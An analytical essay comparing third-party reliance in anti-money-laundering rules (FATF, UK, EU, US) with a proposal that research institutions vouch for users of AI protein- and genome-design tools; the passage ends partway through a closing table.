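# Third-party reliance in anti-money-laundering checks as a model for institutions that vouch for users of biological design tools

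## Customer checks in banking and access to biological design tools

Third-party reliance is an arrangement in anti-money-laundering regulation under which a bank takes on a customer using identity and background checks that another firm has already made. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for biosecurity, in which universities and other research institutions would vouch for staff who want to use AI models that design proteins and genomes, and the models' operators would grant access based on that assurance. In both cases one party checks a person and another admits them, so it is unclear who is responsible when the wrong person is admitted.

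### Customer due diligence

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. If someone who sells drugs or takes bribes moves the money through a few companies, its source can become hard to trace. By the time it buys a flat, it appears to come from a consultancy or a loan. Because large sums can hardly move without banks, governments require banks to find out who their customers are, turn some of them away and report payments that look suspicious. The same checks are used against the financing of terrorism, where the money may come from a lawful source and the concern is where it is going.

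The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for these checks. FATF (2012) adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and has amended them repeatedly since, most recently in June 2026. Countries put the Recommendations into their own law and can adapt them to their legal and financial systems. FATF then assesses the result, but it has no direct authority over banks.

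Recommendation 10 deals with customer due diligence, the checks a financial firm must make on who a customer is, who owns it and what the relationship is for. (Proposals for AI tools have borrowed the everyday name, "know your customer" or KYC.) CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force republishes it, has four elements:

- (a) Identify the customer, and verify the identity from reliable and independent documents or data.
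- (b) Identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company or account, and take reasonable measures to verify that too. Where the customer is a company, the bank has to understand its ownership and control structure.
- (c) Understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship.
- (d) Monitor the relationship for as long as it lasts, and examine transactions to see whether they fit what the bank knows of the customer.

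Each element covers a gap that the others leave. A company with a valid certificate of incorporation can still be a front, so the bank has to identify the person behind it. Knowing who that person is has limited use unless the bank also has some idea what the account is for, because it needs to know what payments to expect before it can spot unusual ones. For example, forty transfers a week from abroad would be normal for a shipping agent but very strange for a retired teacher.

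Banks do most of their checks on a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before the account opens. These checks produce records that one firm can pass to another, such as a copy of a passport, a chart of shareholdings and a note on where the money comes from. Monitoring cannot be handed over in the same way, because only the bank that holds the account is placed to watch the payments passing through it.

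### Why a bank would use another firm's checks

Putting the file together takes staff time, and the customer has to produce the same papers again for every new bank. The work is harder when the customer is abroad, because the bank may have no way to meet them or to judge whether an extract from a foreign company register is genuine, whereas a local firm can do both in a morning.

The better reason for a bank to rely on another firm's checks is that the firm may already know the customer. According to the interpretive note to FATF's Recommendation 17, which CFATF's *Recommendation 17* reproduces, the third party will usually have its own business relationship with the customer, independent of the one the bank is about to form, and will have made its checks under its own procedures. In outsourcing, by contrast, a contractor makes the checks on the bank's behalf, following the bank's procedures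 and under its control. A firm that brings a customer to a bank and supplies the checks it has made is called an introducer. FATF lets countries permit reliance for checks on identity, ownership and purpose, subject to conditions, but the bank remains responsible throughout.

An existing relationship with a customer can make a third party's checks better informed but less impartial. A law firm that has handled a family's affairs for a decade knows things about them that a passport copy doesn't show, but it also has an interest in keeping them as a client.

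### What biological design tools do

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) follows a definition by Sandbrink that covers both tools that propose new molecules and AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence.

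Many of these models work rather like the language models behind chatbots. A protein is a chain of amino acids and a genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, so researchers can treat both as text. A model trained on an enormous number of natural sequences becomes good at predicting which letter belongs at a given place. Researchers can use it to score a mutation by how unlikely the new letter is at that place, or to generate sequences that do not occur in nature.

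Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its collaborators, does this with DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs from every domain of life and can process a million letters at a time. It predicts the effects of variants in human genes such as BRCA1, which matters in breast cancer, without special training for the task, and it generates sequences at genome scale. The result that drew most attention concerned ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, the team trained the model further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, then tested 285 of the resulting designs in the laboratory. Sixteen of them propagated and inhibited their target bacteria.

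People disagree about how much of this counts as invention. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, likens it to training a language model on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of one ballad, and then asking for a poem that begins with the ballad's first line. The comparison seems fair, within limits. According to Arc, the model had close relatives of the target to work from, and the target has just 11 genes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a complete, working genome similar to a known one. This is new, but it is far from producing a virus to specification.

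Protein design is further along. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released ESMFold2, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and protein complexes. Its researchers used the model to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology. The computational search took days, and laboratory hit rates were 36 to 88 per cent for compact designs and 15 to 29 per cent for antibody-derived ones. In October the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the chipmaker NVIDIA released another model, RFD4-Proteina. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that its success rate on computational benchmarks is five to ten times that of earlier models. A doctoral candidate at the institute used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, and the enzyme performed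 many times better than one that had taken months.

General-purpose models have begun to design proteins too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and gave laboratory evidence of binding across five targets.

### Hosted access and open weights

Whether anyone can check the users of such a model depends on how its developer releases it. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the host controls, and users sign in through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The host can ask for a name, keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. If the developer instead releases the model with open weights, it publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy them and run the model privately. The developer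 then has no record of who is using the model or for what, and cannot recall copies.

A single model may be available both through a hosted interface and as a download. Arc offers Evo 2 through a hosted interface, Evo Designer, but has also published the model's parameters, code and training data. By March 2026, Arc had counted more than 100,000 downloads from the model repository Hugging Face. Users could therefore avoid a vetting rule at Evo Designer by downloading the model. Biohub and UW Medicine also describe ESMFold2 and RFD4-Proteina as open. Open models seriously limit any scheme for vetting users. Feldman and colleagues accept that these models bypass access control entirely, and that the scheme therefore needs tools that are available only through a host.

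Part of the explanation is who builds these tools. Many come from academic or start-up laboratories, where scientists publish code and data so that others can reproduce their work, and some have cost very little. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices, compared with a reported $63 million for the language model GPT-4. A tool's host may therefore be a grant-funded university group. Such a group is unlikely to have anything like a bank's compliance department, which makes relying on somebody else's checks more attractive.

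### The concern about misuse

A biological design tool that helps to design a medicine might also help someone who wants to cause disease. Moulange and colleagues describe two concerns. Accurate predictions reduce the time and expertise needed in the laboratory, and new design abilities might lead to agents worse than the known ones. In 2023 they knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to cause harm. Because making and delivering a harmful agent is difficult even with a design in hand, they expected the risk to arise first among well-resourced and technically competent people, in state weapons programmes or existing research facilities. The research facilities are a concern here because universities would be vouching for people who work in them.

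Concern about novices has since grown, mostly over general-purpose models. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

Developers of specialised tools have also taken precautions. Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, and found in tests that the model's output for the proteins of disease-causing viruses was effectively random. *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (Kovac, 2026) quotes Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who commend the precaution but think that others could partly undo it. They consider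 it an open question how easily and to what extent this could be done. They call for new oversight, which could include checks on users.

### Two chains of trust

Suppose a woman who exports ceramics from Porto wants to open an investment account for her holding company at a bank in Luxembourg. A Porto law firm has acted for her for nine years. It has seen her passport, drawn up the company's share register and handled the sale of the warehouse that the money comes from. The firm introduces her to the bank and sends its file. Nobody at the bank has met her, but the staff read the file, decide that they can rely on it and open the account.

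Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants to use a hosted genome-design model to look for viruses that attack the bacteria that cause a tomato disease. Her university checked her degree and references when it hired her two years ago, and its biosafety committee has approved her laboratory project. The research office sends the model's host, an institute in another country, a statement that she is who she claims to be and that her purpose is legitimate. The host keeps a list of universities whose statements it accepts. Her university is on the list, so she gets her login the same afternoon.

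Feldman and colleagues compare their scheme with KYC in general, where a bank ordinarily checks its own customers. Reliance is the nearer match, since their host leaves the checking of the researcher to someone else. Against the four elements of customer due diligence the two invented cases line up like this:

| Element | Exporter, law firm, bank | Researcher, university, host |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Law firm, from the company's papers and her passport | University, from its employment records |
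| Beneficial owner | Law firm, from the share register | No exact counterpart; the nearest is whoever directs the work, pays for it or shares the login |
| Purpose | Law firm, from the warehouse sale and her plans for the money | University, from the approved project |
| Monitoring | Bank, from payments | Host, from requests and the designs that come back |

The empty place in the second row matters because a researcher may be acting for someone else, and an employment record does not rule this out. Banks look for a beneficial owner because their customers may be doing the same. Monitoring is also harder for the host than for the bank. A bank can read the amount of a payment and the name of the payee, but a host often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar protein sequence is dangerous. Feldman and colleagues argue that current methods cannot reliably predict this. A host that learns little from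 monitoring has to rely more on the university's statement.

An institution's statement vouching for a user can be unreliable even if nobody forges a document, because the institution that does the vetting may be weakly supervised. A bank that relies on a law firm's customer checks receives the firm's file but sees little of the work behind it, so it can struggle to tell a careful file from a careless one unless a regulator inspects the firm. FATF lets banks rely on a third party's checks only if that party is supervised. Universities already answer to funders and regulators for much of what they do, but vouching for users of a design tool would be a new task, and it would need its own inspector or an existing one with a wider remit.

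The vetting party may also have reason to approve someone the relying party would want refused. If the Porto firm refuses to introduce its client, it risks losing her fees, whereas the damage from a laundering scandal would fall largely on the bank in Luxembourg. The university wants its researcher's papers and the grants that follow them. Refusing her means an immediate, awkward conversation with a colleague, while the harm from wrongly approving someone is improbable, distant and likely to fall mostly on other people.

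## The case for research institutions vouching for their users

Feldman and colleagues begin *Know Your Scientist* by arguing that a host cannot rely on software to inspect every design and block the dangerous ones. A filter that looks for forbidden words fails once the user rewords the request. A homology search, which compares a new sequence with a library of known ones, can detect a relative of a known pathogen but misses a design that has no close relatives. Functional annotation, which labels a sequence with its probable function, is incomplete. A proper solution would require advances in structural biology, immunology and machine learning that may never come.

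A host can set such filters so strictly that they obstruct ordinary research, or so loosely that they let misuse through. Feldman and colleagues propose that the host also consider whether it trusts the person making the request, as a bank does with its customers.

Developers of general-purpose models could use such checks too. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 biology questions to test which ones language models refuse. They recommend that models answer 149 of these for "verified researchers" but not for the general public, and note that there is little guidance on how to run such access.

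### Applying through an institution

In the first of the proposal's three tiers, a researcher applies for access through her home institution rather than the host. The institution evaluates the request, confirms her identity and job, and vouches that the proposed use is legitimate. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and opens the account based on the institution's approval. Feldman and colleagues define research institutions to include universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, research hospitals and the research divisions of companies. All of them formally employ their researchers, and many have a biosafety committee or an ethics board.

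Each host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding (which brings oversight rules), a clean compliance record or an existing relationship with the host. The, requirements are stricter for riskier models. A host might require little for access to a small protein language model, but limit a model that can design whole genomes to institutions that have shown they can oversee such work. Feldman and colleagues set no minimum, so one host could trust a university that another rejects.

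Some applicants are ineligible whatever their institution thinks of them. They include anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations or the Commerce Department's Entity List, and anyone convicted under biological weapons statutes. The institution checks these lists and the host refuses anyone who appears on them. The lists are objective and easy to consult, but they contain only people and organisations that a government has already identified, so the institution has to use its own judgement about everyone else.

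An institution can also sponsor someone it does not employ, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. The sponsor submits the request, vets the person and the purpose, and provides continuing oversight. If the guest misuses the tool, the sponsor's standing with hosts suffers. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk, though a host can use that sign only if it learns of the refusal.

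Small biotechnology firms are harder to include because many have no office that could do the vetting. The later version of the paper suggests that they find an established institution to sponsor them, or that a new kind of vetting body vouch for them for a fee. The fee would cover the cost of the vetting, but it would also give that body a financial reason to approve its customers.

### Monitoring after access

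The second tier screens the model's output with homology searches and functional annotation. The failures of these tools motivate the proposal, but here they only need to flag designs for a human reviewer, who compares each one with the purpose the user declared. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher developing influenza vaccines, who may well generate sequences resembling viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the host could freeze the output and investigate.

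The institution's statement matters more than it first appears because the reviewer in the second tier relies on the declared purpose that the institution accepted in the first, although Feldman and colleagues describe each tier as having independent value. Someone who had falsely claimed to be working on influenza vaccines would already have an explanation for the very outputs that should worry the host.

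The third tier covers behaviour over weeks and months. Signals include repeated flags, logins at odd times or from odd places, and a drift away from the stated project. Once enough signals accumulate, a person reviews the account, and only a person can suspend it. The later version adds that this review may require considerable expertise and some familiarity with the researcher's work, so the host and the institution should do it together where possible.

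### Losing access

The main penalty is loss of access. A user who lies about a project, bypasses a safety measure or generates designs that don't match the project's declared purpose loses the account. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users, or does nothing about misconduct by its staff, risks losing access for everyone who works there.

A single host may be reluctant to impose these penalties if the user can move to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose that hosts share a registry of revoked users and institutions. They expect this to make institutions careful, because one that lost the trust of the major hosts would in effect lose access to the hosted tools. But the registry could spread one host's mistake to all the others. The later version partly addresses this by limiting reports to objective categories, such as a documented breach of the terms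 of service or a confirmed misrepresentation.

Hosts could introduce all of this through their terms of service, without waiting for a law. Feldman and colleagues also describe ways for the US government to reinforce it. Funders such as the National Institutes of Health could make grants conditional on access controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could bring hosts and institutions together to write a common standard. For the riskiest models, a federal agency could vet individual researchers itself or review the institution's decision.

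### How an institution could sign for a user

A host that receives a vouching letter by email must check whether it is genuine, whether the sender had authority to write it, and whether it is still valid. Two existing systems use digital signatures to address these problems.

One is SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a database of hazardous sequences. Some laboratories have good reason to order DNA that the service would normally deny. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe an exemption token for them, a signed digital file listing the hazards whose DNA the holder may order. Authority to grant exemptions passes down a chain of certificates:

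1. The SecureDNA Foundation, in Switzerland, certifies a national biosafety authority.
2. The national authority certifies the biosafety officers at individual institutions.
3. The biosafety officer certifies the principal investigator who heads a laboratory.
4. The principal investigator certifies the laboratory's members.

A researcher who needs a one-off exemption selects the organism or sequence and sends the request to her biosafety officer, who approves it with a personal security key. For a whole laboratory, software can turn the research registration the officer has already approved into a list of permitted genes and organisms. Members then order under that list with their own certificates, and the DNA goes to the laboratory's registered address. Each order for an exempted hazard also triggers a notice to the principal investigator, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal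 contact. Baum and colleagues add that researchers can buy biosafety vetting and approval commercially.

Much of this would apply to a design tool. The biosafety officer already knows which organisms a laboratory has permission to handle, and the notices would give the institution a record of what its people were doing in its name. But a registration document covers laboratory work, so a project that exists only on a computer may not have one.

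The other system comes from human genetics, where a researcher may need permission from several committees to use datasets held in different places. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing such data, has defined a digital Passport to carry these permissions. As *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* explains, the Passport holds a set of visas, each of which makes a single assertion about the user's role or permissions. A visa in GA4GH's specification has fields for:

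- the issuer, and the person the visa describes;
- the type of assertion and its content;
- the source of the assertion, and the date on which the source made it;
- the time at which the visa expires.

GA4GH's format has an optional field, called "by", that can record what kind of authority made the assertion. A host can also see which organisation vouches for the claim that somebody is a researcher, and how old the claim is.

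The issuer signs each visa separately. GA4GH points out that the host would otherwise need great confidence that the intermediary assembling the Passport had reported the visas accurately. The user then logs in and agrees to release the visas to the service that holds the data. According to GA4GH's *Researcher Identities*, that service must already have a trusted relationship with the committee that granted access, much as a model's host would have a list of trusted institutions.

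*FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* lists five standard visa types, two of which come close to vouching for a user. AffiliationAndRole covers the user's workplace and position, and ResearcherStatus covers whether they are a genuine researcher. The others deal with accepted terms, linked accounts and access to particular datasets. None is designed to state what a researcher wants a design tool for, which is half of what the institution has to vouch for. Hosts could agree on a new type that does, since the format allows additions. For example, GA4GH's registry has included a National Institutes of Health type since June 2020 that combines several dataset approvals in a single visa.

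A valid signature shows the host who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not how long the official who signed it spent on the application.

### One applicant, from request to revocation

Suppose a scientist at a marine research institute wants to use a hosted protein-design model to find enzymes that break down nylon fishing nets. He fills in a form at the institute's research office. The office confirms that he works there, checks the exclusion lists and asks the biosafety officer about the project. It then signs a statement, valid for twelve months, giving his name, position and purpose. The host verifies the signature, finds the institute on its list for that model and opens an account.

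The screening software flags nothing for five months, then flags two designs that resemble proteins from an animal virus. The reviewer sees no connection with fishing nets, but the resemblance could be chance, so she holds the designs and asks the user about them. He replies that he was testing the software. More flags follow, mostly from logins late at night and in another country. When they pass the host's threshold, the reviewer calls the institute.

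By lunchtime, the research office has found that the account holder lent his password to a former colleague, who now works at a three-person start-up and is trying to design a vaccine for farmed salmon. She means no harm, but the institute never vetted her and the host did not know about her. The host closes the account and enters him in the shared registry for a documented breach of its terms.

The institute keeps its place on the list because this is its first case. If it had several more cases and did nothing about them, the host could cut off all forty of the institute's other users, most of whom have never met him. He may think the registry entry is too harsh a penalty for doing a friend a favour. Feldman and colleagues let each host decide how he could contest the entry and how long a review should take.

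### What the institution knows and what it can lose

In that example the host noticed that something was wrong, but the institute found out what it was. The best argument for vouching is that institutions know more about their researchers than hosts do. A host sees an email address, a paragraph about a project and some sequences. A university has the researcher's references and employment record. The people who work with her every day know whether her group studies viruses, and they may be able to tell a real change in research direction from a pretext. Feldman and colleagues conclude that institutions are better placed than model providers to assess qualifications and intentions.

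Vouching should also cost institutions little extra, because they already vet researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review. Most designs have no practical use until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. So most people with a legitimate reason to use a powerful design tool should have somebody who can vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues see little reason to give such tools to people who have no affiliation and do no advanced biological research.

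An institution also has more control over a researcher than a host does. A host can close an account, but an employer can inspect a laboratory, demand an explanation or suspend somebody. Losing an account may mean little to a person planning a serious crime, but a university with two hundred users of the same tool would care a good deal about losing access for all of them, so it has reason to respond to the threat of institution-wide revocation.

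I find nothing in this argument that holds equally for every applicant.

The argument is strongest for long-standing staff and weaker for a visiting scholar who arrived three weeks ago. A vetting body that charges a fee may have no local knowledge. Even for long-standing staff, the person who knows a researcher best is usually her supervisor, who also stands to gain most from her results, while the research office may know little beyond what is on the form. SecureDNA's procedure partly addresses this by having the biosafety officer sign the exemption. The officer has less to gain from the project than the supervisor, but also sees less of the researcher.

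### The limits the authors admit, and how the paper changed

Besides the gap left by open models, Feldman and colleagues accept that vouching is not a complete defence against a state, which could set up a front institution. They expect it mainly to deter lone actors. Moulange and colleagues expected the risk to arise first in state programmes and existing research facilities, so the scheme may be weakest against the people who worried them most. Feldman and colleagues take some comfort from finance, where investigators can sometimes find out who is behind a complicated ownership structure. They acknowledge that hosts would have to set the thresholds for flags and reviews by trial and error, and that no access control fully solves the problem of malicious insiders.

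The paper has two versions, one from February 2026 and one from April, in *Frontiers in Microbiology*. The February abstract describes the proposal as a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. In the April abstract, verification supplements inspection, and effective oversight requires "shared responsibility between research institutions and model hosts". This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the February text already had a section on shared responsibility in almost the same words.

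Two smaller edits matter more. In February, Feldman and colleagues conceded that slow, careful misuse by an insider would be hard to detect. In April, they instead wrote that such misuse has consequences for reputation and access, which is true only if somebody detects it. They also changed their account of the Federal Select Agent Program, the US regime for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which they cite as a precedent. The February version attributed vetting mainly to institutions, whereas the April version attributes security vetting to the government. This makes the program a weaker precedent for a scheme in which the institution does the vetting alone.

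### Who carries the risk

Under the proposal, hosts still choose which institutions to trust, set stricter requirements for riskier models, screen outputs and monitor behaviour. Feldman and colleagues call this an independent responsibility that institutions cannot fulfil, because only the host can see how people use the model. But they also argue that a host would want to adopt the scheme because it reduces the host's exposure to risk by "deferring vetting and attribution to institutions". Misuse would trace back to the user and the institution. Both passages appear in both versions.

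The two positions are compatible if the institution is responsible for its judgement of the researcher, and the host is responsible for its judgement of the institution and for what happens on its own servers. The host's exposure would then fall because it would make fewer decisions that could be wrong.

However, the penalties do not follow this division. The host can close a user's account or cut off access for all of an institution's staff, but the voluntary scheme has no penalty for a host that keeps a careless institution on its list or leaves alerts unread. Such a host would risk only bad publicity and perhaps later regulation, whereas a bank that relies on another firm's checks remains responsible for them. A host that wanted more users could therefore add institutions to its list at little risk to itself, and blame the institution if one of those users did harm.

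## The banking rule that the firm relying on a check stays responsible for it

FATF's Recommendation 17, as republished by CFATF, leaves "ultimate responsibility" for customer due diligence with the institution that relies on another firm's checks. British and European law follow this closely. US law departs from it only where the firm that made the checks has its own federal regulator.

### Recommendation 17, clause by clause

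A government can forbid reliance, and a bank in a country that allows it can still do every check itself. Where the law allows reliance, it can cover elements (a) to (c) of customer due diligence, but never monitoring, element (d).

The Recommendation then sets four conditions. Condition (a) requires the bank to obtain the necessary information on all three elements immediately. A letter from the Porto law firm confirming only that it had checked the ceramics exporter would not be enough, because the bank needs the owner's name to search a sanctions list.

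Under condition (b), the law firm may keep the documents that support the information, but the bank must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the firm will send copies without delay when asked. This saves a good deal of copying, but a bank might not discover that a share register is missing until its regulator asks to see it years later.

Condition (c) is the hardest to meet outside finance. The bank must satisfy itself that the third party is "regulated, supervised or monitored" for customer due diligence and record-keeping, and has measures in place to comply. Supervision for another purpose, such as a dental regulator's oversight of dentists, does not count. The interpretive note further limits third parties to financial institutions and "designated non-financial businesses and professions", FATF's term for a group that includes casinos, estate agents, lawyers, accountants and company-formation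 agents.

Under condition (d), governments should take account of the available information on country risk when they decide in which countries a third party may be based. Without this condition, a law firm could satisfy condition (c) on paper while based in a country whose inspectors never visit firms.

The authorities may relax these conditions when the bank and the third party belong to the same financial group. They may treat the group's own programme as satisfying conditions (b) and (c), and may waive condition (d) if the group's policies adequately reduce a higher country risk. To qualify, the group must apply FATF's rules on due diligence, records and internal programmes, and an authority must supervise how well it does so at group level. Condition (a) still applies, so a Luxembourg bank that relies on its own Lisbon subsidiary must get the customer's details immediately.

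Reliance saves the bank work. The Basel Committee's guidelines for banks, which Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020) reproduces, note that a relying bank may be exempt from making its own checks at the start of the relationship. But the bank is still responsible for the check. Suppose the Porto firm overlooked that the exporter's brother, who is under sanctions, owns 40 per cent of her holding company. The bank's supervisor can pursue the bank for the missed owner, although nobody at the bank made the mistake. The law firm can also be held responsible, since it had its own duty to check its client and has its own supervisor. Recommendation 17 leaves the size of the penalty, and whether the bank can plead that it took care, to national law.

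### Why outsourcing has no such conditions

The interpretive note excludes outsourcing and agency from the Recommendation. If the Luxembourg bank hires a company in Kraków to compare passports with selfies, the bank can inspect the work, correct it or end the contract. The Porto law firm, by contrast, would probably object if the bank tried to inspect its procedures.

The Kraków company therefore needs no money-laundering supervisor, since the bank controls how it works and already has one. The bank does not control the law firm, so FATF requires that someone else supervise it. Supervision under condition (c) replaces the control the bank would have over a contractor, and without either, the bank would have to take the law firm's word for its checks.

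### From 2001 to the present wording

In some countries, banks routinely relied on checks done by the introducers who referred customers to them, partly to spare new customers inconvenience. In its October 2001 paper *Customer Due Diligence for Banks*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, warned that banks might rely on introducers too heavily. It said that a bank remained responsible for knowing its customers even when the introducer was reputable.

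Under its criteria, the introducer's checks had to be as rigorous as the bank's own, and the bank had to secure the right to verify them at any stage. The introducer had to send the bank all the identity documents immediately, and the bank had to review them carefully. Banks were also to check periodically whether each introducer still met the criteria.

FATF's Recommendation 9 of 2003 made this a standard for countries and loosened it somewhat. The bank still had to obtain the information at once, but the third party could hold copies of the documents until the bank asked for them. The third party had to be "regulated and supervised". When FATF rewrote the text as Recommendation 17 in 2012, it also allowed third parties that are only monitored, and it added the exception for groups. The bank remained responsible throughout, and the 2012 text extended that responsibility from identification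 and verification to the customer due diligence measures as a whole.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK put the rule into regulation 17 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2007. A firm could rely on a bank, an auditor, a lawyer or certain other professionals if they consented, but it remained liable for any failure to apply the checks. Regulation 39 of the 2017 Regulations keeps that liability but replaces the consent requirement with a duty to arrange for the third party to keep its documents and supply copies immediately on request. It also forbids reliance on a third party established in a high-risk country, except for some branches and subsidiaries of supervised groups.

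British liability is qualified, because a supervisor may not fine a firm that took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence to comply. A bank would have a defence if it had chosen its introducer carefully and read the file, but not if it had simply filed the introducer's letter away. The same liability applies if the firm uses an agent or an outsourcing provider, so it cannot avoid liability by choosing one arrangement over the other.

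An EU directive currently requires member states to keep ultimate responsibility with the firm that relies on another's check. Regulation 2024/1624 will apply instead from 10 July 2027. EU lawmakers chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because countries had implemented the earlier rules inconsistently. Under *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024), a firm may rely on another "obliged entity", a business or professional legally required to check customers. That entity must apply the regulation's requirements or, outside the EU, equivalent ones, and a supervisor must oversee its compliance. The firm may rely on the entity's checks of identity, ownership and purpose, but remains ultimately responsible for them.

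The EU regulation is stricter than FATF about geography and paperwork. FATF tells governments to consider country risk, while the EU prohibits reliance on firms established in countries it has listed as high-risk, except for a group's own branches and subsidiaries under group-wide supervision. The EU's *Article 49 Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) requires the relying firm to ensure that it can get copies of the identifying information and supporting documents on request. The other firm must send them within five working days, and the two firms must set out the terms in a written agreement.

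According to the EU's *Article 50 Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024), the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority must issue guidelines by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply. They must cover acceptable conditions for reliance, each party's responsibility and how supervisors should approach reliance.

### The American safe harbour

In the United States, a bank that relies on another firm's check can escape blame altogether. The relevant rule requires every bank to have a customer identification programme, a written set of procedures for establishing who its customers are. When the U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators were finalising the rule in 2003, many commenters complained about duplication. A person with a credit card from one company in a group, a mortgage from another and a brokerage account with a third would have to prove her identity to each.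 The agencies agreed that a bank should sometimes be able to rely on another financial institution.

The conditions are still in force, in the text that eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets out:

- The bank's reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution is subject to an anti-money-laundering programme rule and has a federal functional regulator.
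- The other institution signs a contract to certify every year that it has implemented its programme and will perform the specified parts of the bank's identification procedures.

The two firms must also share the customer. *Customer Identification Program*, a chapter of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, lists the only six bodies that count as a "federal functional regulator". They oversee banks, credit unions, securities firms and futures firms.

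The explanation that the agencies published with the rule includes a safe harbour, which frees the relying party from blame if it has met set conditions. A bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it has the contract and the certifications. The burden of proof is on the bank, and if any condition fails, it is solely responsible. The *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking regulators, covers the case of a bank that wants to rely on an identity check made before the rule existed. The bank could justify this by reviewing the other institution's procedures to confirm that they were adequate.

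A bank may also use an agent, such as a car dealer or a mortgage broker, to verify a borrower's identity, but in that case it remains ultimately responsible for what the agent does. An American bank can thus be answerable for a car dealer it directs but not for a brokerage it doesn't control. The bank has to answer for the dealer because no regulator watches how the dealer identifies customers. The brokerage does have a regulator, and the agencies said in 2003 that they expected to share information with each other on whether the institutions met the conditions.

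The safe harbour is also narrow. FinCEN lists what a bank may leave to the other institution: verifying identity, keeping the related records, checking any designated list of terrorists and notifying the customer. A similar provision covers beneficial ownership. Neither covers the purpose of the relationship. FATF would allow a bank to rely on a third party for that information, and purpose is much of what a university would vouch for.

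### Investment advisers, who had no rule to follow

The American condition on supervision soon caused a problem for stockbrokers. Investors often reach a broker through an investment adviser, who knows them better than the broker does. Advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a federal regulator, but no anti-money-laundering programme rule applied to them. One had been proposed but was not final when the brokers' identification requirements took effect. Brokers were therefore "not technically permitted" to rely on advisers for any part of the work, as their trade association SIFMA (2013) wrote in a letter to the SEC.

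SEC staff solved this in February 2004 with a letter saying they would not recommend enforcement against a broker that treated a registered adviser as if the missing rule already applied. The letter was to lapse after a year, or earlier if the rule took effect. The rule has not taken effect, and the SEC's *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2025) is the thirteenth and latest extension. A broker may leave some or all of its identification duties to the adviser, as the law firm Chapman explained of the 2018 letter, and since 2016 the relief has also covered beneficial ownership. To make up for the missing rule, the letters require a contract in which the adviser agrees to run its own anti-money-laundering programme, certify every year that it does so, and tell the broker about suspicious activity it comes across.

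FinCEN finally issued a programme rule for advisers in August 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. Earlier that year, the Treasury's *2024 Investment Adviser Risk Assessment* had reported that proceeds of foreign corruption, fraud and tax evasion were entering the US market through advisers. But the Treasury suspended the rule in August 2025, and FinCEN has since moved its effective date to 1 January 2028. The SEC staff's relief now runs to that date too. FinCEN (2025) also plans to revisit which advisers the rule should cover. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's round-up of the quarter's regulatory developments from late October, lists no further change to the rule.

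For more than twenty years, American brokers have been able to rely on checks by firms that had a regulator but no anti-money-laundering rule to follow. The letters express only the staff's position on enforcement, and the staff can withdraw them. The result is still awkward, because a broker that meets the conditions expects not to be blamed for a faulty check, while the adviser that made the check has broken a contract but no programme rule. This arrangement is also the closest precedent in finance for relying on universities, which answer to regulators for many things but not, so far, for vouching for users.

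| Rules | Whom a firm may rely on | Who answers to the regulator for a bad check |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 17 | Supervised or monitored financial firms and designated professions | The relying firm |
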